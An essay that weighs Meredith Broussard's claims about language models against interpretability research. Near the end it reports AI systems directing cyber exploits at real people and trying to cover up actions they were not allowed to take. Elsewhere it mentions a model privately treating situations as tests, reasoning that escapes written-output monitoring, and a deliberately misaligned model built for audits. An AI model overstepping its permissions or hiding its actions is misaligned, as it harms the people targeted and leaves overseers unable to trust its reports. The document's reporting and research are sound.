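The small model and the large ones are most alike in their training. Engineers first break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually follow this with further training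 that rewards the kinds of answer they want. Scikit-learn's `fit` command also lowers a number, the Gini impurity. Neither procedure needs a sentient being in the computer, so Broussard's complaint about the name "machine learning" applies equally to both.

The results are very different, though. Fitting the tree produces a list of questions about class, sex, age and fare that a patient reader can follow for any passenger, while training a language model produces billions of numbers. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model learns its own strategies during training and nobody programs them directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares this to evolution, whose simple principles produce intricate organisms. Someone who understands natural selection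 still has to study a rabbit's heart to find out how it works.

This is a problem for the third step of Broussard's argument, that the operations used to fit a model explain everything the finished model does. A reader can check that claim for the decision tree, but knowing how a language model was trained leaves most of what it does unexplained.

### Pocket money

For her commentary, Broussard loaded her book into NotebookLM on 8 October 2024, when it ran on Google's large model Gemini 1.5, and asked it to summarise each chapter. She expected the book to suit the program because she knew that a dataset commonly used to train AI systems already included the book without her permission.

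Where Broussard had written about kindergarten children counting pockets, the program wrote about "pocket money" they had collected. She attributes the mistake to next-token prediction, explaining that the model picks the word statistically most likely to follow "pocket", which is "money". As evidence, she used Google Trends, which tracks what people search for. "Pocket data" had very few results for 2004 to 2024, most of them about a Malaysian company called PocketData, while "pocket money" was common. She concludes that language models select popular words rather than good ones.

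A familiar phrase probably did displace an unusual one, but her explanation leaves out most of what the model had to work with. At each step a language model calculates

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The tokens before "money" included the instruction, the summary so far, and presumably the passage about pockets. The popularity of "pocket money" mainly bears on how likely "money" is when only the previous word, "pocket", is known. If only the previous word had mattered, the program could hardly have described the rest of the chapter as well as it did. Search counts can't explain why the program produced the common phrase even though the right answer was available, and they are only a rough stand-in for the text that Google used in training.

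A better test would give the model the same passage many times, sometimes with an unusual phrase and sometimes with a common one, and count the substitutions. Repetition matters because these models often pick at random from the likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, so a second run might have got the pockets right.

Broussard also expected that uploading the book would "re-train a smaller model" on it. She later explained more accurately that the text goes into the context window, the material available to a model while it produces an answer. The model's internal numbers stay the same. Uploading the book was like giving the finished Titanic model a new passenger rather than running `fit` again.

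The program made other mistakes. Its footnotes linked to passages unrelated to the summaries, and its critique of the book referred to "excerpts" although Broussard had supplied the whole text. She suspects the word was either a fabrication or a way for Google to avoid accusations of copyright infringement. NotebookLM may instead have passed only selected passages to the model, which is a common way to handle long documents. Still, she judged the program's short overall summary accurate, and much of her criticism concerns the program's flat, repetitive prose. She found the chapter summaries, which filled ten manuscript pages, boring to read.

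The test used one book and one run, on a model that Google has since replaced several times, so it shows that a fluent summary can be wrong, but not how often. Broussard has better evidence of unreliability from a project with Proof News, an investigative startup. In spring 2024, she and 25 others spent a combined 320 hours testing five major chatbots, which gave inaccurate information about that year's US presidential election more than half the time. Albrecht-Crane (2025) also criticizes NotebookLM, arguing that its underlying mechanism doesn't suit the tasks Google offers it for, especially in education.

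All of this supports Broussard's warning against assuming that computers get things right, but not her further remark that the machine "is not 'aware' at all", which she makes when NotebookLM leaves out the introduction's outline of the book. A hurried student is aware and might still leave out the outline, or misread "pocket data collectors" as something to do with pocket money.

### Looking inside a language model

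Nobody can tell from a large model's training procedure what strategies it has learned, so researchers have to look for them. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in the same month as Broussard's test. Individual neurons in such a network often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of the original. It has 30 million units, few of which are active at once, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. (The researchers call these units "features", but they are not features in the sense of a passenger's age or fare.) They then traced which units influenced which others on the way to an answer, and tested the resulting diagram by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

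In one experiment, Claude completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed units for Dallas activating units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas units, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas activity with California activity, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, it answered Sacramento. The swap shows that Claude reached the answer through Texas rather than relying only on a memorised sentence, although a shortcut that skipped this step also contributed to the original answer.

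Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude can plan a rhyme before it starts a line, even though it produces one token at a time. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the new line. Altering them there changed the probability of the final word, but altering them at later positions had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

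These results weaken Broussard's explanation of language models more than they weaken her examples. She describes the models' output as "basically next-token prediction", which fairly describes its form. But a system that produces one token at a time can still select a word well before producing it, so nobody can infer from next-token prediction alone that a model does no reasoning. Neither experiment tests whether a model feels anything.

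The experiments also show that a language model is much harder to interpret than a decision tree. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Researchers can also find structure that isn't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks that contain only random numbers. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses using the standard analysis of the time. The scikit-learn developers ran a similar check by adding random columns to the Titanic table. The work on Claude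 is partly protected against this problem because changing Texas to California changed the model's actual answer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone, with greater reward for better reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using the method found cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other means. Even when the method works, people are relying on one large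 model to interpret another.

Anthropic's team tried for years to understand a model's mechanisms completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it worries that reading a model's output will catch fewer problems as more of its reasoning goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Researchers at the company Goodfire are more hopeful. They argue that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most people assumed, and found that removing the weakest 92 percent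 of neuron activations raised the model's prediction penalty by only 2.9 percent. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody knows whether this applies to the leading laboratories' unpublished designs.

A reader who has fitted the Titanic tree therefore knows something true about how language models are made, but may expect to learn too much from looking inside one. This also affects Broussard's practical aim, because people who want to challenge a decision based on a large model usually can't follow the steps that led to it. They will often have to ask the system many questions and check the answers, as Proof News did.

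### Is narrow AI still all there is?

"Narrow AI is what we have", Broussard wrote in 2018, meaning systems built for one kind of task. That was a fair description of software at the time, but it already fitted poorly when she tested NotebookLM. Gemini 1.5 could take in text, images, audio and video, and the same program that summarised her book also criticised it.

As of the end of 2026, the lesson no longer fits the leading models. Claude 3.5 Haiku could already answer a question about state capitals and write a rhyming couplet, and newer systems work on longer tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents carry out a full investigation of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents equipped with the translation method did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

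The range of jobs that one model can do matters here, because great skill at a single task isn't evidence of breadth. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best Go players but could only play Go.

These models can summarise a book, write couplets and investigate another AI system. If those count as one narrow task because the models do them all by predicting tokens, the word "narrow" no longer separates these models from what Broussard called general AI.

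Broussard's claim that language models "produce mediocrity, not excellence" also goes further than her test. She was writing mainly about prose, and she may well be right about the summaries she read. But one program's summaries of one book can't show how well other models do at other kinds of work.

How close the models come to the full range of human intelligence is less clear, and a system can be broad without being reliable.

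An error rate that looks negligible in a demonstration can matter a great deal to someone who uses the system all day. If a system had an independent 2 percent chance of error on every question, its chance of answering fifty questions without a mistake would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. This is only an illustration, since some questions are harder than others and real errors are therefore not independent.

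Large models' mistakes support Broussard's advice to check a computer's answers, but they don't make the models narrow in her sense, because a narrow system such as a chess program can't summarise a book at all.

### Ability and sentience

Broussard could accept all of this and reply that ability is not sentience. Her idea of general AI included both, and the evidence so far is about ability. Claude rhymed "rabbit" with "grab it", but that doesn't show whether it experienced anything while writing the line.

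What language models write about themselves is weak evidence for or against their having feelings. They learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so they could describe feelings convincingly without having any. Anthropic, introducing its research on emotion concepts, observes that all modern language models sometimes act as if they had emotions. Its researchers also report finding a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds content missing from its output.

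How much that finding matters depends on the view of consciousness one already holds. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that a mental content is conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, through what he called a global workspace. A functionalist who accepts this theory could treat a similar workspace in Claude as some evidence of consciousness, while a follower of Searle would treat it as more symbol manipulation. Further experiments on Claude could show what the workspace does, but not which of these views is right.

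Understanding is easier to investigate than sentience if it means being able to use information correctly in new combinations. By that standard, the step from Dallas through Texas to Austin shows a little understanding, and the pocket money example shows a lapse. If understanding requires experience, it is as hard to test for as sentience. The evidence therefore doesn't refute Broussard's statement that a computer "has no sentience, and it has no soul", but her tutorials don't establish it.

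Broussard's other reply, that people still choose the data and decide how models are used, holds up well. Someone put her book into a training dataset without asking her, and Google decided to market NotebookLM to writers. Anyone harmed by such a system can reasonably ask who made the decisions behind it.

But the people who choose a system's purpose do not choose everything it does. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is hard to reconcile with Broussard's picture of a computer that executes a command and waits for the next one, at least if a command means what the user intended.

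It also weakens the reassurance she draws from explaining how AI works. Her book calls the process behind song recommendations "procedural and unthreatening", and in 2025 Broussard wrote that she usually goes out of her way to explain that AI is merely another technology and not an existential threat. She is surely right about song recommendations. But a system that breaks into someone's computer does the same damage whether or not it feels anything, so an entirely procedural process can still be dangerous, depending on what it can do and what people have connected it to.
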